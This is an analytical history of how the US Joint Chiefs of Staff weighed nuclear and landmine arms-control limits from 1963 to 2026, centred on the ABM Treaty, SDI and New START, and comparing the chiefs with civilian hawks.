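At a National Security Council meeting in April 1970, Admiral Thomas Moorer, standing in for General Wheeler, said that the chiefs' basic aim was not to jeopardize the country's security. Nixon replied that they "damn well had better" give that prime consideration. Of the four options, Nixon then dropped only the one the chiefs preferred. Poole thinks a likely reason was that Congress would never have paid for its 12 sites.

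General Royal Allison, the Air Force officer who represented the chiefs on the negotiating team, did much to keep them behind the American offers. When the planning staff wanted to change the existing offer early in 1971, he warned that a major new proposal from the chiefs would look like an attempt to sabotage the talks. He also argued that the offer let the United States do whatever the Soviet threat required. In February the chiefs agreed to keep supporting it, provided that weapons programs already approved were not slowed. Poole credits Allison with persuading them almost single-handedly.

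#### The terms of June 1971

On June 30, 1971, Moorer sent Defense Secretary Laird the chiefs' terms in a *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)*. Under their terms, each side could have four sites with 400 interceptors in all. One site could protect the capital, and the others had to protect missile fields. The chiefs also wanted the defensive treaty and an accompanying limit on offensive missiles to lapse automatically unless the two governments reached a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within two years. They strongly recommended "an active program of hedges" to keep American security from deteriorating.

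The two-year clause is evidence of the chiefs' motive. They wanted a treaty that would expire because they saw Soviet eagerness to limit American defenses as their best leverage for limiting Soviet missiles, which were growing in number while the American total stayed the same. Officers who mainly wanted a predictable rival would have asked for lasting limits.

After he retired, Allison gave another motive in *Strategic Arms Limitation*, an interview with the Boston public broadcaster WGBH. He said that arms limits "by and of themselves do not increase national security," but that money was finite and buying ever more long-range nuclear weapons would leave less for conventional forces. The budgets of the time support him. In September 1970 Nixon ordered that strategic programs show no visible cuts while the talks lasted, and the Pentagon had to take $3 billion from its conventional forces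 instead. But the chiefs kept asking for more strategic weapons in return for accepting an agreement, so saving money on nuclear arms was probably a real motive for Allison and a weaker one for the chiefs as a group.

#### The ban that Laird preferred

The most far-reaching proposal was to ban missile defenses altogether. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, favored a ban because it would be easier to define and verify, cheaper, and popular. The American offer of August 1970 had included a ban as an alternative to defending the capitals. In July 1971 Allison reported that he was the only member of the delegation who opposed seeking one.

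Laird agreed with Smith, at least for a time. On August 2 he told Moorer that a ban was his first choice, because he saw no military reason to defend two missile fields. Moorer conceded this but thought two sites would give the Army a base from which to expand to the original 12. Laird accepted two or three sites as a fallback. In 1969 he had also been readier than the chiefs to give up biological weapons.

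The chiefs argued against the ban in papers to Laird on July 31 and August 6 and in person to Nixon on August 10. Allison had already set out the military reasoning in March. He argued that a ban would spare the Soviet Union the expense of getting past American defenses and would hurt American research. He also argued that it would not solve the problem of verification, because the Soviets could keep air defense radars that were hard to tell apart from missile defense radars. He later told WGBH that having no defenses would give an enemy "a free ride," whereas even one site would complicate planning an attack.

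The chiefs got their way on August 12, when Nixon ordered his negotiators not to propose a ban until the two governments had reached agreements on both defensive and offensive weapons. But Kissinger and Nixon had their own reasons for not proposing one. Kissinger thought a proposal would wreck the bargain he had already made with Moscow, and Nixon wanted to keep Safeguard. A week before the order, Kissinger had told Moorer privately that he had to put forward various alternatives because of the "dovish people" around him, and that some of the papers were dummies. On the scale, the chiefs rate as "opposed" to a total ban, and Laird, the civilian hawk in this case, was more willing to accept one.

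The same order settled how the treaty should treat defenses that nobody had yet built, such as lasers, a technical question that mattered 14 years later. Some officials wanted to ban them. The chiefs objected, and Moorer asked, "How can you ban something not yet invented?" Nixon decided that the treaty should allow research, development and testing of such systems and prohibit only their deployment. But in September Allison warned Moorer that the American negotiators had left a record suggesting the United States wanted neither to have nor to develop them.

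### The night of May 25, 1972

By the spring of 1972 the chiefs were more worried about missile submarines than about missile defense. The Soviet Union was building submarines quickly, and the first new American ones, called Trident, were years away. On March 6 the chiefs told Laird that they wanted no agreement of any kind without limits on submarine missiles. Three days later, Kissinger told Laird that "if Moorer can't line up the Chiefs, then maybe we shouldn't reappoint him."

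In April, Brezhnev conceded most of what Washington wanted. Each side could defend its capital and one missile field, and a separate five-year agreement on offensive weapons would allow the Soviets 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles. Moorer said on May 1 that the chiefs would endorse these terms on the condition that the government speed up Trident at once. On May 19, Kissinger told skeptical members of Congress that the treaty included the defense of Washington because the chiefs had insisted on it. The chiefs had wanted all three sites, and Moorer, who was in the room, noted afterward that they had only been choosing between two pairs.

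The last dispute, on May 25, was about submarines rather than missile defense. Nixon was in Moscow, and the Soviets wanted to keep a group of older submarines outside the limits. When General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, telephoned Moorer with the proposal, Moorer advised delay. Haig reported the president's "grievous distress." Moorer then convened the service chiefs by telephone and told them they could either refuse or say that a compromise was better than no agreement. Westmoreland said, "We could live with compromise," but Zumwalt was much angrier.

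At 6:54 that evening Moorer gave Haig the chiefs' answer. They still preferred the limits of 62 and 950, but they would "acquiesce" rather than lose the agreement, provided the government accelerated its own weapons programs. Haig asked for "a warmer endorsement." At 8:47 the chiefs were on the telephone again, looking for another word. Westmoreland suggested "accept," but Ryan and Zumwalt thought the word implied they had a right to reject their commander in chief's decision. Zumwalt proposed "in accord," and at 9:24 Moorer read Haig the new text. The chiefs had also dropped a request that some of the older submarines' missiles count toward the 950, but they kept the condition about weapons programs.

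The wording changed from "acquiesce" to "in accord" within two and a half hours, during which the chiefs received no new information about Soviet submarines. The final wording alone makes them seem much more satisfied with the offensive agreement than they were, so their position counts here as "accepted under pressure."

### The treaty and the three assurances

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites at least 1,300 kilometers apart, one at its capital and one at a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Neither side could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

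On June 2, a week after the signing, the chiefs sent Laird their conditions for endorsing the results. They wanted three assurances, the equivalent of the safeguards of 1963, in a formal program that the government would review every year:

- a broad range of intelligence operations to check Soviet compliance
- aggressive modernization of American forces
- vigorous research and development.

They also listed projects they wanted, including the B-1 bomber, Trident, new nuclear material for warheads, and immediate work on the defenses around Washington, and they opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. Moorer repeated these positions to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On August 3 the Senate consented to the treaty by 88 votes to 2. It approved the offensive agreement, which allowed the Soviets more missiles than the United States, by the same margin.

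The chiefs' position on the ABM Treaty itself fits "accepted with conditions." The treaty allowed two sites, half the number they had asked for in 1971, but they did not advise rejecting it, and they stated their conditions explicitly. The documents show bargaining for programs more clearly than any other motive. They also give some support to the theory that militaries prefer offense, because although the chiefs resisted a total ban, they put up less resistance to the reduction from 12 sites to two than they did over Soviet submarines.

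Congress then broke part of the bargain by never funding the defense of Washington. The Army's one missile field site, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, was 90 percent complete in mid-1972, and the Army shut it down in 1975. President Carter canceled the B-1, although President Reagan later revived it, and the first Trident submarine entered service only in 1981. If the chiefs had valued the treaty only for what they got in return, they should have turned against it in these years. Moorer did so in retirement, saying in WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations* that he would not have supported the treaty had he known that Congress would refuse the Washington site. The chiefs who succeeded him continued to support it, so they must have had reasons beyond the original bargain.

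The ABM Treaty is weak evidence that officers accept limits more readily than civilian hawks do, because so few hawks voted against it. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was the hawk who most disliked the outcome, and his complaint overlapped with the chiefs'. He attached an amendment requiring any future treaty to give both sides equal numbers, which the chiefs had been recommending since November 1971.

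### The removal of General Allison

Jackson had fought to save Safeguard in 1969, arguing that defending fewer than two missile fields made no military sense. The treaty allowed the defense of only one. During the Senate hearings, Jackson asked Allison to confirm that a Soviet first strike would destroy 96 percent of the Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. Allison answered that he knew of no credible study with such a result. By Allison's account, the figure came from a rough calculation, and Jackson's young aide Richard Perle sat behind the senator, whispering to him.

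The chiefs as a body agreed with Allison. The OSD Historical Office's chapter *SALT II* reports that in late 1972 they thought a first strike on Minuteman extremely unlikely, because the inaccuracy and unreliability of Soviet missiles and the effects of the atmosphere on warheads would make one "extremely difficult, if not impossible." The Air Force, which owned Minuteman, considered the danger greatly exaggerated, while the defense secretary's civilian staff pressed for cuts in the number and size of Soviet missiles. The officers were less alarmed than the civilians, the reverse of what worst-case planning would lead one to expect. But the Air Force had a stake in the answer, because calling its missiles vulnerable could lead Congress to stop buying them.

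Jackson wanted Allison off the delegation and got his way. Edward Rowny, the Army general who replaced Allison, said in an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Jackson got to name the chiefs' representative at the next talks in partial exchange for supporting the ABM Treaty. Jackson chose Rowny, a friend of 20 years. By Rowny's account, Moorer had an admiral in mind and told him that anyone else would choose his representative "over my dead body," but gave in the next day.

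The date of the deal is less certain than its substance. The Senate approved the treaty in August, with far more votes than it needed. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 789, Conversation 4*, a log of subjects without a transcript, lists Rowny, the chiefs and the head of the Air Force among the topics that Nixon, Kissinger and Jackson discussed on September 30, 1972, the day Nixon ratified the treaty. Another of the foundation's logs, for a conversation on December 13, 1972, groups Rowny with Jackson's recommendations on the arms control agency and the delegation. According to the Pentagon's history, the administration did Jackson the favor because it expected to need his help in the Senate with the next treaty. The White House may have done it in return for his help with both treaties.

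Jackson told Allison that he had become "one of those disarmers." The charge did not fit Allison's record, since he had been the only American delegate to oppose a total ban on missile defenses and had fought every proposal to stop putting multiple warheads on missiles. Moorer said in retirement that Allison "did what I told him to do," but that he had already thought of replacing him because Allison had held the post too long. Allison retired in the spring of 1973, after telling Jackson that the senator had ruined his career.

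The affair changes how to read later testimony. Officers who support a treaty may be showing loyalty to the president who appoints them, but after 1973 they also knew that a hawkish senator could end a career. Allison thought Moorer gave way because Jackson had influence over the Navy's programs. An officer's public support for a limit was therefore not always the safe choice.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

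On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to find a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless. The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. The Joint Chiefs had encouraged Reagan's interest in defenses at a meeting that February, but few people in the Pentagon had expected him to announce anything so ambitious.

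#### The broad reading of the treaty

The ABM Treaty forbade the development and testing of missile defenses in space. On October 6, 1985, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that it allowed the development and testing of defenses based on new physical principles and barred only their deployment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986), Pentagon and State Department lawyers based this "broad" reading on the arguments that the treaty defined missile defenses by the technology of 1972 and that the Soviets had refused to ban exotic weapons during the negotiations. Gerard Smith, who had led those negotiations, said the broad reading would gut the treaty. After European allies complained, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the "narrow" reading, though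 it considered the broad one fully justified.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had sat on the 1972 delegation with Allison, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. In his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, he judged the legal question ambiguous but thought the old reading of the treaty was enough for the entire planned program of $26 billion over five years, even if Congress provided all the money. Claiming more would also weaken the American complaint that a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty. Nitze reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office was "strongly in favor" of claiming the wider freedom at once.

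Nitze did not say who held the opposing view, so his memorandum cannot show whether the chiefs disagreed with Weinberger about the legal interpretation. Their predecessors in 1971 had wanted the same freedom to develop and test future defenses that the treaty allowed under the broad reading. Allison's warning to Moorer in September 1971 is evidence that the American negotiators had not secured that freedom. The chiefs of 1985 had the same general interest in keeping technology open, so indifference to research would not explain any reluctance on their part.

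#### What the chiefs put in writing

The best document from the chiefs themselves favors missile defense. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman, sent the director of the missile defense program a *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)* that set requirements for a first phase. Crowe wrote that missile defense could let the United States rely on a mix of offense and defense instead of offensive weapons alone. The first phase had to blunt the opening wave of a Soviet attack, about 4,700 of the 8,500 warheads in a first strike. It also had to provide near-perfect protection against small or accidental attacks and leave a person time to decide before the system fired.

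The requirements were much more modest than the goal in Reagan's speech. The first phase was meant to make a Soviet planner uncertain enough that he would not attack. Allison had justified two sites in 1972 on similar grounds. The chiefs were also responding to civilians, because a Pentagon directive required them to supply requirements. A service can state requirements without spending its budget, but paying for the system may mean giving up a bomber.

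#### The hawks' complaint

In July 1989 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published an attack on the services' lack of enthusiasm. Tarver and Spring (1989), in *Why America's Military Services Balk at the Strategic Defense Initiative*, compared the generals to the officers who had once dismissed tanks and aircraft carriers. They also made more specific charges:

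- During the budget review of early 1989, the chiefs recommended cutting $20 billion from the program's five-year budget of $40 billion and confining it to research. Defense Department civilians persuaded President George H. W. Bush to keep $33 billion.
- General Larry Welch, the head of the Air Force, had left missile defense off his list of priorities, which consisted of two bombers, a missile, a fighter and a transport plane.
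- The Army supported the program more than the Air Force did.
- Crowe reportedly recommended that the United States stop insisting on a right to deploy defenses after an agreed waiting period. This would have brought it close to the Soviet position.

Some of this evidence is second-hand. Tarver and Spring took the account of Crowe's advice from a newspaper, and the report on Welch from Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican champion of missile defense. They also had a reason to make the chiefs look obstructive, since they wanted Bush to overrule them. But they quoted one on-the-record statement, from General Robert Herres, the vice chairman, who said in October 1988 that the chiefs' view was "that we should continue to abide by the ABM Treaty" until it was clear that the country should withdraw, and for what purpose.

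Tarver and Spring offered several explanations. New defenses would compete for money with weapons the services had already chosen, at a time when defense budgets were shrinking and Congress had cut the program by more than a quarter since 1985. The chiefs feared that if the treaty ended, the Soviets would build a nationwide defense faster than the United States could. Civilians had not told them whether or when they meant to deploy anything. Air Force planners had spent four decades thinking about offensive weapons. Lieutenant General Harley Hughes, a former deputy chief of staff, said that the years in which a space defense first became effective would be the most dangerous of the next 20.

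The budget explanation fits the evidence best. Officers who mainly feared a Soviet lead would have protected research as insurance, but the chiefs reportedly asked to halve its funding. They could tolerate research alone because it threatened no other program, whereas building the system would have meant fewer bombers and missiles. The difference between the Army and the Air Force also supports this explanation, since the Army stood to run the ground-based interceptors and the Air Force had the most expensive offensive programs to lose. Air Force planners would also have gained a mission in space, as Tarver and Spring kept reminding them, but they evidently valued it less than the bombers.

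In 1971 the chiefs wanted more missile defense than the civilians would give them, but in the 1980s they wanted less. By 1971 Congress had already refused to pay for 12 sites, and the 1972 budget request for Safeguard was about $1.3 billion, when Nixon was holding defense spending to $74.5 billion. The 1980s program, by contrast, might have grown to any size, and nobody could say who would pay for it.

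The chiefs' position in 1988 and 1989 on continued adherence to the ABM Treaty counts as "supported." They asked for no new programs in return, and Herres's condition concerned only when the policy should change. The civilian hawks were clearly less favorable. Weinberger's office had wanted to loosen the treaty's limits in 1985, and Tarver and Spring wanted Bush to amend or leave it. They also advised Bush to take the subject away from the chiefs and have them refer Congress's questions about the treaty to him. This advice suggests that they did not expect the chiefs to testify on their side.

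### The withdrawal of 2001

President George W. Bush announced on December 13, 2001, that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002 after the required six months' notice. Bush argued that it kept the country from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Donald Rumsfeld, who was serving as defense secretary for the second time, had long been one of the strongest advocates of missile defense.

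Too little is known about what the chiefs privately advised Bush to place that advice on the scale. Doing so would require the kind of evidence that exists for 1971, such as a memorandum to the secretary of defense or minutes of a meeting with the president. Public statements cannot replace such evidence, because agreed wording can differ greatly from the advice that preceded it, as it did in May 1972.

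The chiefs' motives in the 1980s do not show whether they would have supported Bush's withdrawal from the treaty. The Soviet Union was gone, so they no longer had to fear losing a race to build nationwide defenses. Bush's proposed system was aimed at small attacks, the case in which Crowe's 1987 requirements had called for near-perfect protection. Both changes would have made withdrawal easier to accept. But missile defense would still have competed with the services' other weapons for money, which gave the chiefs a reason to want it small.

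In March 2004, 49 retired generals and admirals, including Crowe, asked Bush to postpone deploying the missile defense system that followed US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They wanted the money spent on securing nuclear materials abroad and protecting American ports. They complained that the system was expensive and untested, but did not ask Bush to return to the treaty.

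## Comparison across treaties: when chiefs backed limits and when they refused

The gas, naval and missile defense cases have unusually full records, but they cannot show how often uniformed leaders accept a limit that civilian hawks oppose. The table below therefore includes limits the chiefs refused and uncontested treaties. It covers ten American decisions from 1963 to 2026, nine on nuclear weapons and one on landmines.

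In the last column, "yes" means the chiefs were clearly closer than the hawks to accepting the limit. "Weakly" means that the gap was small, that it appeared only after a president pressed the chiefs, or that the hawks were split.

| Limit | Chiefs | Leading civilian hawks | Price the chiefs asked | Outcome | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Accepted under pressure | Opposed | Four safeguards | Senate consented, 80 to 19 | Weakly |
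| SALT II, 1979 | Accepted with conditions | Opposed unless rewritten | A new land-based missile, better monitoring, larger defense budgets | Senate never voted | Yes |
| Keeping to the SALT limits, 1985 | Accepted with conditions | Opposed | Full funding of new strategic weapons | Reagan kept to them until 1986 | Weakly |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Supported | Divided | None | Senate consented, 93 to 5 | Weakly |
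| Comprehensive test ban, 1995 to 1999 | Accepted with conditions | Opposed | Six safeguards | Senate rejected it, 51 to 48 | Yes |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | Opposed | Opposed | Exceptions for Korea and for mines that guard antitank mines | United States did not sign | No |
| START III below 2,000 warheads, 2000 | Opposed | Opposed | A full study first | No treaty | No |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Supported | Supported | None | Senate consented, 95 to 0 | No |
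| New START, 2010 | Supported | Opposed | No ban on conventional warheads for long-range missiles | Senate consented, 71 to 26 | Yes |
| Keeping New START's limits after February 2026 | Not public | Opposed | Not public | Limits lapsed | Unknown |

### How the safeguards worked in 1963

The chiefs had resisted test bans for years before they endorsed one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told McNamara that a ban on all tests would let the Soviet Union conduct underground tests too small for American instruments to detect. That spring General Taylor worried that "we have been against many things but have made no affirmative proposals," and asked the chiefs' planning staff for a positive position. According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961 to 1964, the staff tried to write one and failed.

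On July 2 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a narrower ban that still allowed underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspectors. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a paper on the offer, *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), but did not send it. The paper set six requirements for such a ban. The chiefs doubted that his offer met the first two, which were that the Soviet Union should have no important lead in nuclear technology and that secret Soviet tests should not shift the military balance.

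By August 12 the chiefs supported the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* shows how they got there. They kept both requirements but added that a treaty that did not fully meet them was still acceptable if it brought enough advantages elsewhere. Two of the July requirements, continued underground testing and readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, changed from conditions on the treaty into promises the government had to make alongside it. The chiefs had turned their objections into requests for programs, which a president can grant without reopening talks with Moscow.

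The chiefs' military assessment changed less than their conclusion. They still thought the Soviet Union led in very large weapons and would keep that lead. In July they had listed six fields in which secret tests could bring the Soviets progress that the United States could not match. In August they called such progress "a relatively minor factor" as long as safeguards were adequate. In between, they questioned the government's experts. The head of the Los Alamos laboratory and two senior government scientists thought the Soviets could make no major advance without a substantial risk of detection, while the head of the rival Livermore laboratory was less sure. The chiefs also gave weight to political gains, above all a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing.

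Each safeguard addressed a specific fear. Underground tests would protect American progress in weapons design, and well-funded laboratories would keep their scientists. Readiness to test in the atmosphere would guard against the Soviets suddenly withdrawing and starting a new round of tests, and better detection would guard against cheating. No safeguard addressed the chiefs' most serious worry, that "euphoria" would make the West relax.

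General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that the chiefs had found the treaty to be a net military disadvantage and that he approved it for political reasons. He denied that anyone had forced him. Poole thinks it would be very difficult to find another reversal by the chiefs as abrupt, and he notes that none of the dire consequences they predicted came about.

The bargain weakened the treaty as an arms control measure. Kennedy promised congressional leaders all four safeguards, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, with all the later tests underground. The treaty ended fallout from American tests but did little to slow the development of weapons, which largely explains why the chiefs could accept it.

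### The chiefs against Senate opponents in 2010

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also restored the on-site inspections that ended when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009. Senate opponents, led by Jon Kyl of Arizona, argued that the inspections were too weak, that the treaty would hamper missile defense and that Obama could not be trusted to modernize the arsenal.

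Two serving generals answered these points in June, according to *Arms Reduction Treaty Would Make U.S. Safer, Officials Say* (Daniel, 2010), a report from the Pentagon's news service. General Kevin Chilton, who headed Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, said he was concerned that the Russian arsenal could change significantly without the United States detecting it. Without the treaty, the United States would have no inspectors in Russia. The treaty also forbade converting launchers for offensive missiles into launchers for interceptors. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran missile defense, said he "wouldn't do that anyway" because it would make the defenses less effective. For modernization, the administration planned to spend $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers over a decade and another $80 billion on warheads and laboratories, which Chilton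 called essential.

Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to the Senate that New START had "the full support of your uniformed military." The Washington Times reported that he wrote the letter the same day it was requested by Senator John Kerry, who was leading the ratification effort. Mullen argued that if the treaty failed, the military would need other ways to monitor Russian forces, and defense officials said these would have to be diverted from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Inspections therefore offered the military predictability with fewer resources than additional surveillance would require.

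During the negotiations, the chiefs had also rejected a Russian proposal to ban conventional warheads on long-range missiles. The United States was considering such weapons as a way to strike any place on earth within an hour. The chiefs did agree that every warhead on a long-range missile, nuclear or not, would count toward the limit. This concession limited them little because they did not plan to put conventional warheads on the missiles the treaty covered. The Pentagon's main projects for fast conventional strikes involved gliding warheads on a new kind of missile, which the treaty did not cover.

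Thirteen Republican senators voted for the treaty. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that only one of Reagan's leading national security advisers opposed it, and he suspected that many senators voted no to protect themselves in Republican primaries. Krepon spent his career promoting arms control, so he is not a neutral judge of their motives. But the gap between the chiefs and the Senate hawks is plain from the letter and the vote. Loyalty to Obama explains the chiefs' position only in part, because several retired commanders of the nuclear forces also endorsed the treaty.

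In 1963 the chiefs demanded the safeguards, whereas in 2010 Kyl demanded more money for nuclear weapons in return for his vote. The administration raised its spending plans in response, but he still voted against the treaty.

### Landmines: a refusal that held

The 1997 landmine convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them. It allows no reservations, so a government has to accept all of it or stay out.

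President Clinton called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel landmines. In April 1996 fifteen retired senior officers published an open letter urging him to ban them. They included Norman Schwarzkopf and David Jones, who had been chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the SALT II debate. The serving chiefs disagreed. In July 1997 all six of them and ten commanders of American forces in the field signed a letter to the Senate opposing a bill that would have stopped new American use of the mines from 2000. It became known as the "64-star letter" because each of the 16 signers wore four stars.

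The chiefs wanted to keep antipersonnel mines for two uses. In South Korea, minefields would slow a North Korean invasion, which would start only about 35 miles from Seoul. American forces also mixed small antipersonnel mines with antitank mines to keep enemy soldiers from removing the antitank mines. The small mines disabled themselves within hours or days, so the chiefs thought they did little of the harm to civilians that had inspired the ban.

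American negotiators asked for exceptions for both uses at the final conference in Oslo in September 1997. The other governments refused, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. He told the Pentagon to find alternatives for use outside Korea by 2003 and for use in Korea by 2006.

No safeguard could have saved the agreement, because in 1997 the Army had no substitute for its mines. Safeguards work when money or research can replace what a limit takes away, as underground tests replaced many atmospheric tests. The refusal is also evidence against professional honor as a strong motive, because mines are the standard example of a weapon that kills soldiers and civilians alike. The retired signers of 1996 came from the same profession as the chiefs, and several had fought among mines, but they were no longer responsible for defending Seoul.

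Hawkish senators sided with the chiefs, so on this limit the two groups did not differ.

#### The European withdrawals

Several European armies that had accepted the convention have since rejected it. On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they cited the growing threat from Russia and said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice." Finland followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

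The four ministers were civilians and did not have the final say, so their statement is only indirect evidence of what uniformed leaders advised. In Lithuania, the decision belonged to the president and parliament, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. In Finland, General Janne Jaakkola, the head of the armed forces, spoke publicly himself. In late 2024, months before the government decided, he raised the question of bringing mines back.

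Poland and Finland behaved as the usefulness theory predicts. They had joined the convention only in 2012, when a land war with Russia seemed remote. Mines work much as they did then, but both armies now think they may have to defend their own borders, just as American forces thought they might have to defend South Korea's.

### The same limit at two dates

The comprehensive test ban helps show what moves the chiefs, because they opposed it in 1963 and accepted it in the 1990s. Congress halted American testing in 1992, and in August 1995 Clinton decided to seek a treaty that banned every nuclear explosion, however small. The Pentagon had wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests. The chiefs accepted the total ban with six safeguards, including a large program to check old warheads by computer and experiment, and a right to leave the treaty if the government could no longer vouch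 for an important weapon. By then the United States had a mature arsenal and had already stopped testing, so the ban mostly restricted other countries. The chiefs made the same argument for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

Six former defense secretaries, including Melvin Laird, were among the civilian hawks who still opposed the test ban in October 1999, and the Senate rejected it that month.

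In May 2000, Russia wanted a third Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START III, to lower the limit to 1,500 warheads. The chiefs told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they supported the range of 2,000 to 2,500 agreed in 1997 but not a lower one. Admiral Jay Johnson, the head of the Navy, was "quite uncomfortable" going further without an analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Joint Chiefs of Staff 'Uncomfortable' With Start III Reductions Below 2,000-2,500*. Nobody had asked the chiefs for that analysis. John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement and now chaired the committee, apparently called the hearing to head off a lower number at the coming Moscow summit.

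Two years later, after the administration had completed a review of nuclear forces, the chiefs endorsed the Moscow Treaty, which set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. The rules were also much looser, counting only warheads ready for use. In testimony published as USINFO's *Top U.S. Military Official Highlights Moscow Treaty Benefits* (2002), General Richard Myers, the chairman, praised the freedom to store warheads instead of destroying them and to keep bombers and submarines for other missions. He also welcomed the absence of new inspections at sensitive American sites. Eight years after that, the chiefs accepted 1,550. In 2000 they had evidently objected less to the number itself than to its being chosen before they had studied it.

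### Conditions in 1979 and 1985

SALT II is the clearest case of chiefs who wanted something in return for their support. Early in 1979 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) told Defense Secretary Harold Brown in a memorandum that the draft would not serve the national interest unless several ambiguities were cleared up. They wanted assured access to the radio signals from Soviet missile tests and freedom to move the planned MX missile among many shelters. With these, they could accept the treaty as "a modest but useful framework." They asked Brown to send the memorandum to President Carter, but Brown apparently never did.

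General Jones gave nearly the same advice in public. In *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, an article based on his Senate testimony, Jones (1979) called the risks acceptable if the country modernized its forces, and regretted that the government had not heeded the chiefs' similar conditions in 1972. His private and public advice matched so closely that he was probably not just being loyal to Carter. The chiefs also wanted the defense budget to grow by 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had promised 3 percent. According to Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus*, Senators Henry Jackson and Jake Garn demanded fundamental changes to the treaty itself. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote.

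Both governments went on observing most of the limits anyway. In 1985 Reagan had to decide whether to continue, and Weinberger wanted to stop. The chiefs were less committed to the limits than their earlier advice to Reagan suggested. Kelley (1985) reported in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)* that they could accept either of two policies. The United States could keep to the limits, which would hardly affect its new weapons for two or three years, or renounce them and set its own.

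The chiefs were firmer about money. That autumn, Weinberger's civilian staff collected proposals for military responses to Soviet treaty violations. Crowe replied in November that the chiefs could not support additional programs that took money from those already planned. He added that they had approved a proposed 50 percent cut in strategic arms on the assumption that modernization would continue nearly intact.

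The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that it was "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable." Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, attacked it, but Time counted no more than a dozen senators against it. Richard Perle, one of the leading hawks in the Reagan Pentagon, had championed the original 1981 proposal to abolish these missiles, so the chiefs favored the treaty more than Helms did but not more than Perle.

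### The lapse of New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year, but the United States did not reply, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026).

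The chiefs' advice is not public. The nearest evidence from a serving officer is a remark by General Anthony Cotton, quoted in The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. While he headed Strategic Command, Cotton urged "serious consideration" of putting several warheads back on each land-based missile. The remark does not show that he wanted the limits to end. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, also favored preparing to add warheads, and she told senators that the country could do so while keeping the limits for another year (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026).

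The reasons the chiefs gave in 2010 for backing the treaty had weakened by 2026. No inspectors were visiting Russian bases, so chiefs who valued the treaty for its inspections would have had less reason to defend it. China's arsenal was also growing outside any treaty.

### The Russian General Staff

If the motives are general, officers in other countries should share them. CNA (2024), a research organization that works for the US military, studied how Russia makes decisions on nuclear arms control. It found that authoritative Russian military writings treat arms control as important for planning the country's nuclear forces predictably and limiting arms racing. The General Staff, the headquarters that plans Russia's wars, has the most expertise, and its influence depends partly on whether it can keep information from civilians. Its writers also want limits on some conventional weapons, especially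 intermediate-range ones.

This supports the idea that predictability is also a motive outside the United States. It gives weaker support to the claim that officers sometimes favor arms control more than civilian hawks do, because the findings come from published writings and do not compare officers with hawkish Russian civilians.

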